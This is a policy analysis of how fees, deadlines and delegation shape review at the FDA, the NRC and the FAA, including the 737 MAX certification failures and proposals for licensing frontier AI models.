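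Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might accept this risk. A missed deadline is obvious to everyone and quickly brings a penalty, such as a smaller budget. The damage from a poor approval is uncertain and hard to measure, and it may appear years later, if at all, so an official who weighs the two will tend to put meeting the deadline first.

The FDA's economists also disputed the second study's analysis, in *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli). The two studies share a lead author and a method, so neither independently confirms the other. They still give reason to worry about decisions made close to a deadline, though the size of the danger remains unsettled.

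### Life-years gained and lost

The benefits of faster access to good drugs could outweigh the harm from any bad approvals that deadlines cause. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated both for the act's first decade. It put the value of faster approval at $7 billion to $11 billion for drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion for consumers, or $14 billion to $31 billion in total. At $100,000 for each year of life, that total equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

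They compared this gain with the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the act and later withdrew for safety reasons. Their upper bound for that harm was about 56,000 life-years, which is 84,000 below their lowest estimate of the gain.

The gains and losses in this calculation measure different things. The gains are sums of money converted into years of life, and they include company profits, so they are not a count of patients who lived longer. The losses leave out drugs that injured people but stayed on the market with stronger warnings. The upper bound on the losses may still overstate the act's harm, because it includes harm from drugs that the FDA might have approved without the act. The result makes it likely that the act did more good than harm overall, but it doesn't show that every part of the act was beneficial. A later deadline might have kept most of the gain and avoided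 some of the loss.

### Staff, deadlines and the industry's seat

The act funded more reviewers, set deadlines for their work and gave the industry a regular role in negotiating the terms. People who praise or criticise "user fees" often mean only one of these three changes.

The 2003 study by Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues isolates the effect of staffing, because it tracks the number of staff separately from the source of their pay. The two deadline studies address the effect of deadlines by comparing drugs that went through the same fee-funded agency at different times relative to a deadline. Philipson and co-authors evaluate the fee program as a whole, so they can't say which part produced the benefit.

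The effect of a deadline also depends on staffing. Suppose a thorough review takes 2,000 hours and each reviewer works 170 hours a month. One reviewer needs almost 12 months, so a 10-month deadline cuts the review short by 300 hours. Two reviewers finish in about six months, so the deadline doesn't affect them. A legislature that sets a deadline before it provides the staff can expect hurried reviews, while an agency that already has enough reviewers might meet the same deadline without reducing quality.

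None of these studies isolates the effect of the industry's role in negotiating the terms of review. Every new drug reviewed since 1992 has gone through the negotiated system, so there is no comparison group within the FDA. Measuring the effect would require a similar agency with the same staff and deadlines but no negotiation. The safety problems near deadlines could also arise in an agency funded entirely by taxpayers if Congress imposed the same deadlines, so they are not evidence that companies bought leniency, though they don't rule it out.

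### The appropriations floor and the layoffs of 2025

Congress wanted the fees to add to its own contribution and not replace it. The FDA may collect and use them only under conditions that Gaffney sets out:

1. Congress's appropriation for the FDA's salaries and expenses, without fees, must at least equal the 1997 amount after adjustment for inflation.
2. The annual appropriations acts must provide for the fees.
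3. The agency must spend at least as much tax money on drug review as it did in 1997, again after adjustment.

If the appropriation falls below the floor, the statute requires the FDA to refund the fees. Other FDA programmes have similar rules, and in fiscal year 2024 some were much closer to their spending floors than drug review was.

| Programme | Spending floor | Tax money spent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
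| Prescription drugs | $278.5m | $395.0m | 42% |
| Medical devices | $240.9m | $280.0m | 16% |
| Generic drugs | $127.7m | $149.6m | 17% |
| Biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs) | $25.9m | $35.8m | 38% |
| Over-the-counter drugs | $12.9m | $38.2m | 196% |

In April 2025 the FDA began laying off about 3,500 staff. Reviewers kept their jobs, but many of the people who supported and trained them did not. Former officials told Gaffney that about half of the agency's fee negotiators had left. It was hard to replace anyone because of a hiring freeze and a rule that allowed one new employee for every four who left.

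The cuts raised the possibility that the FDA would breach its spending floors. The third condition depends on what the agency spends, so even if Congress appropriated enough money, the FDA could fall short by employing too few people to use it. In 2024 the drug programme could have cut its tax-funded spending by about $116 million without breaching the floor, but a slightly larger cut would have put roughly $1.5 billion in fees at risk. Gaffney suggested that Congress add a delay so that the agency could restore its spending before it lost the fees.

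The collapse he feared had not happened by August 2026, when the FDA sent companies their invoices for the next year. The floor deters legislators from replacing taxes with fees, but the episode still showed that it gives little protection against an administration that wants to shrink the agency and is willing to risk losing the fees.

Some of that administration's health officials distrusted the fees themselves. Calley Means, an adviser to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had pointed to them as evidence of industry corruption. Children's Health Defense, the group Kennedy founded, warned of potential conflicts of interest. Makary disagreed with Means, calling the fees "a wonderful program", though he wanted to lower them for small companies and individual inventors. The industry answered that fees never depend on the outcome of a review. That is true of a single application, but it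 doesn't address the critics' concern that an agency will hesitate to displease the companies that pay for most of its drug reviewers.

### The negotiations for 2028 to 2032

The FDA's power to collect drug fees expires on September 30, 2027. Talks on the renewal began in September 2025, according to *FDA User Fee Talks Offer Clues On Upcoming Reforms* (Brossi, Werner and Reynolds, 2026). The health secretary must send the agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027. A lapse would cut off most of the money for drug review, so Congress treats the renewal as a must-pass bill, and members attach other FDA changes to it.

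The industry had far more access to the talks than the public did. Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026* that reaching the agreement took 127 negotiating sessions. By the time the FDA confirmed in May that the negotiations were over, it had held seven consultation meetings with patient and consumer groups (FDA, 2026). At the sixth, in April, those groups received an overview of an agreement that had already been reached. The FDA's summary records their concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026).

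The industry's seat in the talks helped it win a large concession on what it would pay. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that conduct their first human trials abroad. By April 2026 the penalty had become a discount of about $2 million for companies that conduct them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The concession did not affect whether the FDA would approve a drug, so it is evidence of influence over the terms of the system but not over individual decisions.

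The FDA published the proposed commitment letter on August 14. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the discount would halve the application fee for applications that include data from at least one early American trial begun after October 1, 2027. Only companies based in the United States could claim the small-business waiver. These provisions need legislation, and they would make the fee a tool of industrial policy as well as a source of revenue. If the revenue target stays the same, other companies will have to pay more. Generic drug makers raised this objection in their own talks, when the FDA proposed waiving fees for new American factories.

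If an inspection finds problems at a factory, the letter would also let the company meet the FDA to discuss its repairs, and let the agency extend the deadline once, by three months. At present, the FDA may have to reject the application because the repairs can't be finished in time, which forces another round of review. An outside assessor would also study first-round reviews, including missed deadlines and extensions. The assessment described in the letter covers the process and its outcomes at approval, but testing Carpenter's findings would also require following the drugs after they went on sale.

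The FDA (2026) scheduled a public meeting on the proposal for September 16 and accepted written comments until October 16.

### Proposals for an FDA-style regulator of AI

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. They argue that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI badly, first because the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed substance at a fixed dose, whereas a developer can keep changing a model after approval, and other companies can build it into their own software.

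Carpenter and Ezell argue that the harms from AI also make approval difficult. Regulators can't put reliable probabilities on the worst outcomes, and the damage may spread to people who never used the model. Responsibility is also divided among the many companies involved in building and using it. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval permanently. They expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests, which might make approval workable later. They ask whether a regulator could make a sound decision at all, which comes before the questions of fees and deadlines.

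Salvador (2024) is more confident and proposes a design in *Certified Safe*. It would apply only to the largest AI projects, which would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and would be monitored afterwards. The FDA similarly requires companies to get permission before testing a new drug in people and again before selling it.

The parallel is weaker at the first gate. A drug company can support its request to begin human trials with laboratory and animal studies of the drug itself. A developer seeking to start a training run has no finished model to test, so the regulator would have to judge its plans, its security and the behaviour of earlier models. Salvador acknowledges that reliable experiments and clear standards for deployment are among the hardest parts of the scheme. He also wants a way to exempt safe models early to keep the burden down. A legislature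 that adopted the gates would still have to decide how to pay the people who operate them.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, published *Lessons from the FDA for AI* in 2024. It considers the FDA's approval requirement most valuable for the information it produces. Companies run trials and hand over the results because they can't sell a drug without doing so. A similar power over AI would help a body such as CAISI, which relies on voluntary agreements. The FDA also weighs a drug's risks against its benefit for a particular disease, which would be difficult to copy because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single benefit to measure. The report offers lessons for designing a regulator but doesn't plan its budget or review periods.

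*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, comes closest to the FDA's funding model. It proposes a licensing body funded by fees and would require licences to train powerful models, operate large computing facilities and build certain applications. Like the FDA, the body could refuse approval, but the plan does not include PDUFA's commitment to review times in return for fees. ControlAI wants to stop the most dangerous development, so a slow regulator is a smaller problem for it than a hasty one. Delay would matter more to developers, especially if a 10-month review could outlast a model's time at the frontier.

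At the FDA's current fee rate, 20 model submissions a year would bring in about $92 million, more than nine times CAISI's budget. But the FDA spreads its costs over about 3,000 annual product charges, while only five developers have testing agreements with CAISI. If one of them delayed its models for a year, a regulator funded by these fees could lose a fifth of its income.

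## Reactor licensing at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: fees by the hour

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States. The FDA charges a set price for each drug application, but the NRC bills a reactor developer for every hour its staff spend on the case. President Trump has claimed that this rewards slow reviews. That claim can be tested against the NRC's accounts and a few recent applications. Since 2024, Congress and the White House have changed what reviews cost and how long they may take.

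### Where the money comes from

The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 made the NRC almost wholly dependent on fees by requiring it to recover about 100 percent of its budget from applicants and licence holders. Reactor owners objected to paying for work that did not benefit them, and between 2001 and 2005 Congress lowered the share in steps to 90 percent. The NRC must now recover its whole budget except for the cost of certain excluded activities, under the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which Congress passed in December 2018.

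According to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), Congress gave the agency $971.5 million for that year.

| Part of the 2026 budget | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded activities | $152.6m | Taxpayers |
| Service fees | $188.2m | Applicants and licence holders, mostly by the hour |
| Annual fees | $630.6m | Licence holders |

The service fees are user fees for reviews and inspections. The annual fees are a levy that brings in 77 percent of the fee income, close to the 80 percent that the FDA gets from its annual programme fees. Licensees of the 95 operating reactors pay most of the levy. For each reactor, they owe $5.55 million plus $325,000 towards regulating spent fuel and closed reactors. The 2018 act caps the main charge at its 2015 level plus inflation, and the cap is currently $6.54 million.

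The excluded activities include fee exemptions for universities, discounts for small businesses, support for states that regulate radioactive materials themselves, and preparation for new types of reactor. Congress can therefore spare the operators of existing reactors from paying for work that mainly helps others, but taxpayers must then pay for it.

The NRC sets its hourly rate by dividing the cost of its staff and overheads, $788.9 million, by the 2.34 million hours that its 1,582 full-time programme staff spend directly on their work. The rate for 2026 is $337, of which about $154 pays for those employees and the other $183 pays for support staff, computers, rent and similar overheads.

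The rate was $318 a year earlier. It rose mainly because the NRC lost about 121 of these employees, many of them through the government's resignation programme. The costs behind the rate fell by 3 percent, but the hours fell by almost 9 percent, so each remaining hour covered more of the overhead. Losing reviewers therefore makes reviews more expensive as well as harder to staff.

### Whether hourly billing rewards delay

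On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of "prolonged timelines that maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development" (Federal Register, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025).

The NRC does not raise its income by planning for more review hours, because Congress fixes its budget for the year. The agency must collect service fees first and then set annual fees to recover the rest. If it expects reviewers to spend 30,000 more hours on applications than the year before, applicants pay $10.1 million more and annual fees fall by the same amount, or about $106,000 per reactor.

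The reverse happened in 2026. The NRC expected its service fees from power reactors to fall by $15.5 million, partly because it had finished one large design review and found quicker ways to renew licences. A government shutdown also reduced billing. Owners of existing reactors made up for the lost billable hours through the annual fee, which rose by $235,000 per reactor. The fall in service fees accounts for about $163,000 of that increase.

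A weaker version of the criticism still holds, because the NRC loses nothing from a slow review even though it gains nothing. A fixed price would put some pressure on managers to control the hours. Under hourly billing, the applicant pays for every extra question, including those that turn out not to matter. Long reviews might also help the agency argue for a larger budget the following year, and Congress has little financial reason to refuse when fees cover 84 percent of the cost.

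The fee depends on the hours reviewers work, not on how long the review takes. A review that needs 60,000 hours costs $20.2 million at the full rate whether 20 reviewers complete it in two years or 40 complete it in one. The fee doesn't grow while an application waits for a reviewer, but the developer still has to pay its engineers and lenders.

The order also says that 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while two of those authorised since have entered service. But the NRC authorised other reactors in the later period that their owners have not brought into operation, so licensing was not the last obstacle for those projects. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* notes that new plants are notoriously expensive and that cheap natural gas had long strained the industry's finances.

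### NuScale, Oklo and Kemmerer

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, asked the NRC to certify its small reactor at the end of 2016. The agency accepted the application in March 2017 and completed its safety evaluation about 41 months later, in August 2020. NuScale said that preparing the application took more than $500 million and two million hours of labour. The NRC now normally charges at most $33.6 million to review a new design for certification, so even a large cut in that charge would have saved NuScale only a small part of what it spent.

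The design was new to the reviewers because it relied on natural circulation to cool the reactor core, while the NRC had written many of its rules for large reactors with pumps. The NRC therefore spent some of the time deciding what its rules should require. It then certified the design by issuing a regulation, which took effect in February 2023. About two and a half of the six years passed after the staff had finished their safety evaluation.

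NuScale later applied for approval of a more powerful version. The NRC accepted that application in July 2023 and approved the design 22 months later, in May 2025. It billed by the hour for both reviews, so the improvement more plausibly came from the reviewers' familiarity with the design and the company's experience of the process than from the fee.

Oklo, a California company, applied in March 2020 for a licence to build and run a 1.5-megawatt reactor in Idaho. The NRC refused in January 2022 because the application lacked information about possible accidents and about which parts of the plant mattered for safety, but Oklo remained free to apply again. More reviewers might have reached the refusal sooner, but they could not have supplied the missing analysis. However, Oklo's reactor was far smaller than those the rules were written for, and some of the dispute may have been over how much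 analysis such a small plant needs. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an application is incomplete or the standard is unclear.

The third case is Kemmerer, a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming designed by TerraPower. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, TerraPower applied in March 2024 after years of preliminary work with the agency. The NRC accepted the application in May 2024 and planned to decide by August 2026. It later moved the target to the end of 2025 and issued the permit in March 2026, three months after the new target but five months before the original one.

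NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's Natrium reactor on December 1, 2025 (NRC, 2025). The evaluation came in 11 percent under budget, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*. The environmental review took 16 months and came in 25 percent under budget, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026). TerraPower paid by the hour throughout, so hourly fees alone do not make a review slow.

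The executive order doesn't fully explain the speed either. The American Nuclear Society's *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025) reports that the NRC first shortened the schedule in February 2025, three months before Trump signed the order, because the draft safety evaluation was ahead of schedule. The agency made the larger cut in July, after the order.

Environmental work did not delay the Kemmerer permit, because the safety evaluation took longer. The permit came about three months after that evaluation ended, and those months included a mandatory hearing, which the NRC had streamlined. A contested hearing, in which opponents challenge the application, can add much more time. Such hearings often used to take years, according to an NRC statement reported in The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

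An NRC official told Cowboy State Daily that Kemmerer was the seventh recent review of an advanced reactor design, and that all seven had finished on time or early and within budget. The agency sets those schedules and budgets itself, and generous ones are easier to meet. The 27 months it first allowed for Kemmerer now look generous.

### A discount for advanced reactors

Congress lowered the price of review for advanced reactors in the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. Since October 1, 2025, companies seeking approval for an advanced reactor have paid only for reviewers' salaries and benefits, not overheads. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) added this reduced rate to the fee rules, and the NRC set it at $148 an hour for the first year. It is now $154, less than half the full rate. The discount also covers pre-application discussions,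 which can expose gaps like those in Oklo's application while they are still cheap to fix.

Taxpayers pay the overheads that these companies no longer cover. The NRC set aside $19.4 million for this in 2026, which would support about 106,000 hours of discounted work at $183 an hour. The discount makes applying cheaper but doesn't change how many hours a review takes or how many reviewers are available, so shortening reviews would depend on other reforms. The discount could lengthen the queue if it attracts more applicants.

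### Deadlines and caps

In the executive order, Trump told the NRC to adopt fixed deadlines in place of its non-binding schedules. It would have at most 18 months to decide whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. The NRC could stop counting time toward a deadline only for "applicant failure." Caps on hourly fees would enforce the deadlines.

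The NRC introduced the fee caps first and left the deadlines to a later rule. For applications it accepts on or after October 1, 2026, the fee cannot exceed a published maximum for that type of request. The agency must set a lower cap when an application looks simpler than it assumed in setting the maximum. It can raise a cap only if the applicant caused a substantial delay or a significant increase in work, could reasonably have prevented it, and was not reacting to something the NRC had done.

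The published figures also imply how many staff hours the agency expects each review to take. For most reactor applications, it lists one cap at $337 an hour and another at $154, and both include the same payments to contractors. For a new standard design approval, the caps are $32,656,000 and $16,552,000. Dividing the difference between the caps by the $183 difference between the hourly rates gives 88,000 staff hours. At $337 an hour, those hours cost $29.7 million, which leaves $3 million for contractors. The same calculation works for other applications. The last column assumes the 1,481 hours a year that the NRC expects from each full-time employee.

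| Application | Cap, full rate | Cap, reduced rate | Implied staff hours | Full-time reviewers needed to finish in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New standard design approval | $32.7m | $16.6m | 88,000 | 40 |
| Design approval that builds on an earlier one | $16.2m | $7.9m | 45,000 | 20 |
| Construction permit | $18.3m | $10.0m | 45,500 | 20 |
| Operating licence | $21.7m | $10.7m | 60,000 | 27 |
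| Combined licence with no earlier approvals | $30.1m | $14.6m | 85,000 | 38 |

These are upper limits, and the NRC excluded unusually troublesome reviews when it calculated them. They still indicate roughly how much work an 18-month deadline requires. The agency expected to lose 96 full-time positions from its reactor programme in 2026. Those positions provide about 142,000 hours of work a year, enough to review three construction permit applications at the cap.

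If a construction permit took 60,000 hours instead of 45,500, an applicant charged the full rate would pay $23.2 million under the old system, including contractor costs, and $18.3 million under the cap. The NRC has promised not to recover the $4.9 million difference from this applicant or from other licence holders, so taxpayers would presumably bear it. The agency considers such an overrun unlikely and says it would continue the review if one occurred.

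Some commenters on the proposal thought that staff might avoid work that could exceed a cap, and that applicants might answer questions slowly once they had stopped paying for the time. The NRC disagreed, arguing that the caps would push reviewers to find the most important safety issues early. There is no evidence yet for either prediction. The direct financial pressure on the agency looks modest, because Congress appropriates its budget whether or not a review exceeds the cap. The pressure on managers would come mainly from having to explain overruns to the White House and Congress.

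### Changes to the standards and the procedure

The order gave the NRC until November 23, 2026 to rewrite its regulations. POWER Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that after one year the agency had completed five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more. By September it had proposed almost all the rest, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. The largest is a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called perhaps the most consequential in a generation.

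One important change began before the order. In the 2018 act, Congress asked for a licensing system for reactors of any type, and the commissioners approved it in March 2026 as Part 53 of the NRC's rules. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that applicants using Part 53 propose their own risk measures and targets and show how their design meets them. Many requirements in the older rules are specific instructions. Part 53 should help companies whose reactors don't fit those instructions, as NuScale's didn't. It also requires more of reviewers, who must judge whether an applicant's estimates of rare accidents are sound.

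On October 22 the agency finalized a rule that lets developers who have tested a reactor in an Energy or Defense Department programme reuse the results when they apply for a commercial licence. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* notes that applicants must still identify differences between the test reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety. Reliable test results would address the kind of gap that made Oklo's application fail more directly than a deadline could.

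A rule on contested hearings followed on November 3. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says the rule applies to proceedings that the NRC announces from December 3. The most complex hearings should finish within 18 months, simpler ones within 12, and the simplest within six. Hearings will now begin soon after the NRC admits an objection, instead of after the staff finish their technical review. Running the hearing and the review at the same time could save months without removing any step, but opponents may end up arguing about an evaluation that the staff are still writing. After public comments, the agency abandoned a plan to bar non-lawyers from representing organisations.

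The NRC also wants to narrow environmental review. Under a proposal of July 7, it would mostly consider radiation and security and leave out effects such as noise and dust, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026). Applicants could prepare the environmental documents themselves. POWER Magazine's *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal* reports that the NRC also cited a 2025 law that lets applicants pay an extra fee for a faster environmental review. Judging by Kemmerer, these changes would shorten the total wait only where environmental work takes longer than the safety evaluation.

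### Results by late 2026

The NRC marked the order's first anniversary in May 2026 with a list of achievements, which appeared in POWER Magazine. The list included the Kemmerer permit, 18 licence renewals and the first approval to restart a reactor, Palisades in Michigan, that had already entered decommissioning, the process of permanently retiring a plant. The NRC had also renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, its fastest licence renewal review.

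These decisions came before the fee caps and the new hearing rule took effect, so neither can have caused them. Management attention, the agency's earlier efforts to simplify renewals and better applications may all explain them. The order's 18-month limit is also stricter than the record so far. Kemmerer took 22 months from acceptance to permit, and TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate the plant. Some reviews have become longer. The NRC recently extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports.

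### The dispute over safety

Critics fear that the NRC will meet its deadlines by reviewing applications less carefully. Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". He warned that the remaining staff would eventually have more work than they could do. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that senators at the hearing asked about skipped steps, and that the White House had proposed cutting almost 200 more full-time employees in fiscal year 2027. Near-total fee funding did not protect the NRC's workforce, because the executive branch can cut staff even when licence holders pay for them.

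The NRC's independence is also in question. The order told the agency to reorganise in consultation with its team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project, and to rewrite its rules with the White House budget office. In June 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had been chairman under Biden. The remaining commissioners know they could lose their jobs too, and it is harder for the agency to let a deadline slip when the president has set it.

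The reformers reply that excessive caution also does harm. Trump argued in the order that when the NRC holds up a reactor, it ignores the risks of other energy sources, such as pollution. Joe Dominguez, head of Constellation, the largest American operator of nuclear plants, attended the signing. NBC Los Angeles quotes his complaint that the industry was "answering silly questions, not the important ones". On this view, a reviewer with less time will drop the trivial questions first.

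The agency adds that applicants must meet the same requirements as before and that it will continue to review them independently. This fairly describes the hearing rule and the test-data rule, but not the whole programme, because the order also told the NRC to reconsider its radiation limits. Campbell points out that Part 53 already omits the draft's requirement that plants keep public exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable". Loosening the standard as well as speeding up reviews could add risk even with enough staff.

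Reviewers may not drop only the trivial questions, since it may take work to discover which ones are trivial. During NuScale's first review, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, warned that boron, which helps control the nuclear reaction, could become diluted in parts of the cooling water after an accident. NuScale changed its design in response. The staff were close to finishing by then, so a strict deadline might have left less time to deal with the problem.

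In November 2026 the NRC moved to limit that committee to reviews required by law and to issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. The Vanguard USA reports that the committee's chairman supports it. The committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, but it would presumably still review a new reactor such as NuScale's. The change would save an estimated $390,000 a year, or 0.04 percent of the agency's budget, so any real benefit would have to come from shorter reviews.

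Evidence from drugs approved close to a deadline gives the critics some support, but a similar study of reactors would be very difficult. The FDA approves dozens of new drugs a year, and thousands of patients soon take them, whereas the NRC approves few new reactors, which take years to build and rarely have serious accidents. If hurried reviews do let mistakes through, accident statistics are unlikely to show it for decades. Design errors found during construction, or when TerraPower applies for its operating licence, would be an earlier sign.

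## Aircraft certification at the US Federal Aviation Administration: review delegated to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. American manufacturers pay no fee for this review, unlike drug companies and reactor developers. Taxes, including those on air tickets and fuel, fund the agency's staff, and Congress regularly bars it from adding user fees without specific permission. The FAA therefore gets no extra money when it receives more applications. It copes by authorising the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the review on its behalf. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has named the FAA as a model for regulating AI.

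### From certification plan to approval

A new airliner goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves a design, or for an amended certificate if the aircraft is a new version of an old one. The FAA decides which rules apply and writes special conditions for features that the rules don't cover.
2. The manufacturer writes certification plans. Each covers one part of the aircraft, such as the flight controls, and explains which tests or analyses will show that it meets the rules.
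3. The FAA chooses which findings of compliance to make itself and which to delegate.
4. The manufacturer carries out the tests and analyses, and FAA staff or the manufacturer's authorised engineers check the results. FAA pilots join some of the test flights.
5. The FAA issues the type certificate. A separate group at the agency decides what training pilots need.
6. Each aircraft that leaves the factory needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

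Congress has let the agency delegate findings to private individuals since 1950. The FAA used to appoint and supervise the engineers who did this work individually. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which the FAA created in 2005, the company selects the engineers and manages them in a special unit. They must apply the rules as an FAA engineer would, but the company pays their salaries and decides their promotions. Boeing therefore pays for much of its own review through salaries instead of fees.

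In 2019 Boeing had about 1,500 of these engineers, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a staff of about 45. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate that year that ending delegation would require roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The manufacturer's engineers also know the design better than almost anyone the FAA could hire.

### The flight control software on the 737 MAX

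Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as an amended version of an airliner that first entered service in the 1960s. The new version's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down.

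The original MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. The revised software relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A false reading from that sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly.

Early in the programme, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including work on the flight controls. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA test pilots knew about the change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system, which did not prompt the FAA to look more closely. Boeing's chief technical pilot also persuaded the FAA's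 training group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, after five years and 110,000 hours of work by its own staff. At the hourly rate that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges in 2026, those hours would have cost Boeing $37 million. But FAA engineers told the inspector general that they first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, nearly two years after certification.

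On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA issued instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. In December, it estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

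### Pressure, capacity and missing information

The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020 after an 18-month investigation, described intense commercial pressure on the programme. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX, so it had a reason to play down MCAS. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, while the safety assessment assumed a response within about four. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorised engineers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

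The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing had shown it to be safe. Different groups had received information about the software in fragments. The panel also thought that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced engineers.

A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical of the certification system. It reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures, and defended delegation as necessary. It also doubted that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have led to closer scrutiny. These findings are consistent with those of the other reviews if the procedures themselves were the problem, because they allowed Boeing to change a critical system without every responsible FAA engineer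 finding out.

A review fee would have addressed only part of this problem. It could have paid for more engineers in the overseeing office, who might have asked better questions. But if the FAA had repeated a random one in 20 delegated findings, it would have had only a 5 percent chance of picking the one on MCAS. To choose its checks well, the agency had to know what had changed, and it depended on Boeing to tell it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS.

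### The 2020 act and Boeing's lost authority

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The agency approves each engineer a company selects for its ODA unit, and the law penalises managers who interfere with these engineers' work. The FAA cannot delegate findings on a new safety-critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

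The act also set up an expert panel to examine how companies use delegation. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which made retaliation against the engineers harder, but managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and furloughs.

The FAA separately took back a narrower power, the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. It stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in November 2019 and, because of manufacturing defects, for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts, and the FAA then capped production. From September 29, 2025, it let Boeing issue some certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. Throughout these years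 Boeing kept its broader authority to make findings about designs.

Certification appears to have slowed since the crashes. The smallest MAX, the MAX 7, first flew in March 2018 and still had no type certificate at the end of 2025. In October 2025 Boeing postponed the first delivery of its 777X, once due in 2020, to 2027. Gulfstream's G700 business jet received its certificate in March 2024, more than a year later than planned, which its parent company attributed to additional software checks. The G700's delay suggests that closer FAA scrutiny added time across the industry. Boeing's delays are harder to attribute to scrutiny because the company also had to fix defects, such as a MAX engine anti-ice system that could overheat. In all these examples, the effect of the 2020 act can't be separated from the effects of a more cautious agency or more complicated aircraft.

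### Anthropic's aviation-style agency

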